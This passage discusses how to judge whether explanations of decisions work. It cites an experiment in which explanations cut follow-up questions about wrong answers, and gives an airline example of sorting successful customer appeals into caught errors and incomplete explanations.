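Another sign is that the same person asks the same question twice, since the first answer may have addressed the wrong foil. But the absence of questions proves little. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, an explanation reduced the share of people likely to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer from 65.3% to 27.6%.

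The airline should sort successful appeals by why they succeeded. If a customer notices that the €640 in the message should be €460, the explanation worked, because it let the customer find the error. If the appeal succeeds because frequent flyers are exempt from the limit and the message never mentioned the exemption, the explanation was incomplete. Other frequent flyers probably received the same message and did not appeal, so the airline should look for their cases as well as correct the template.
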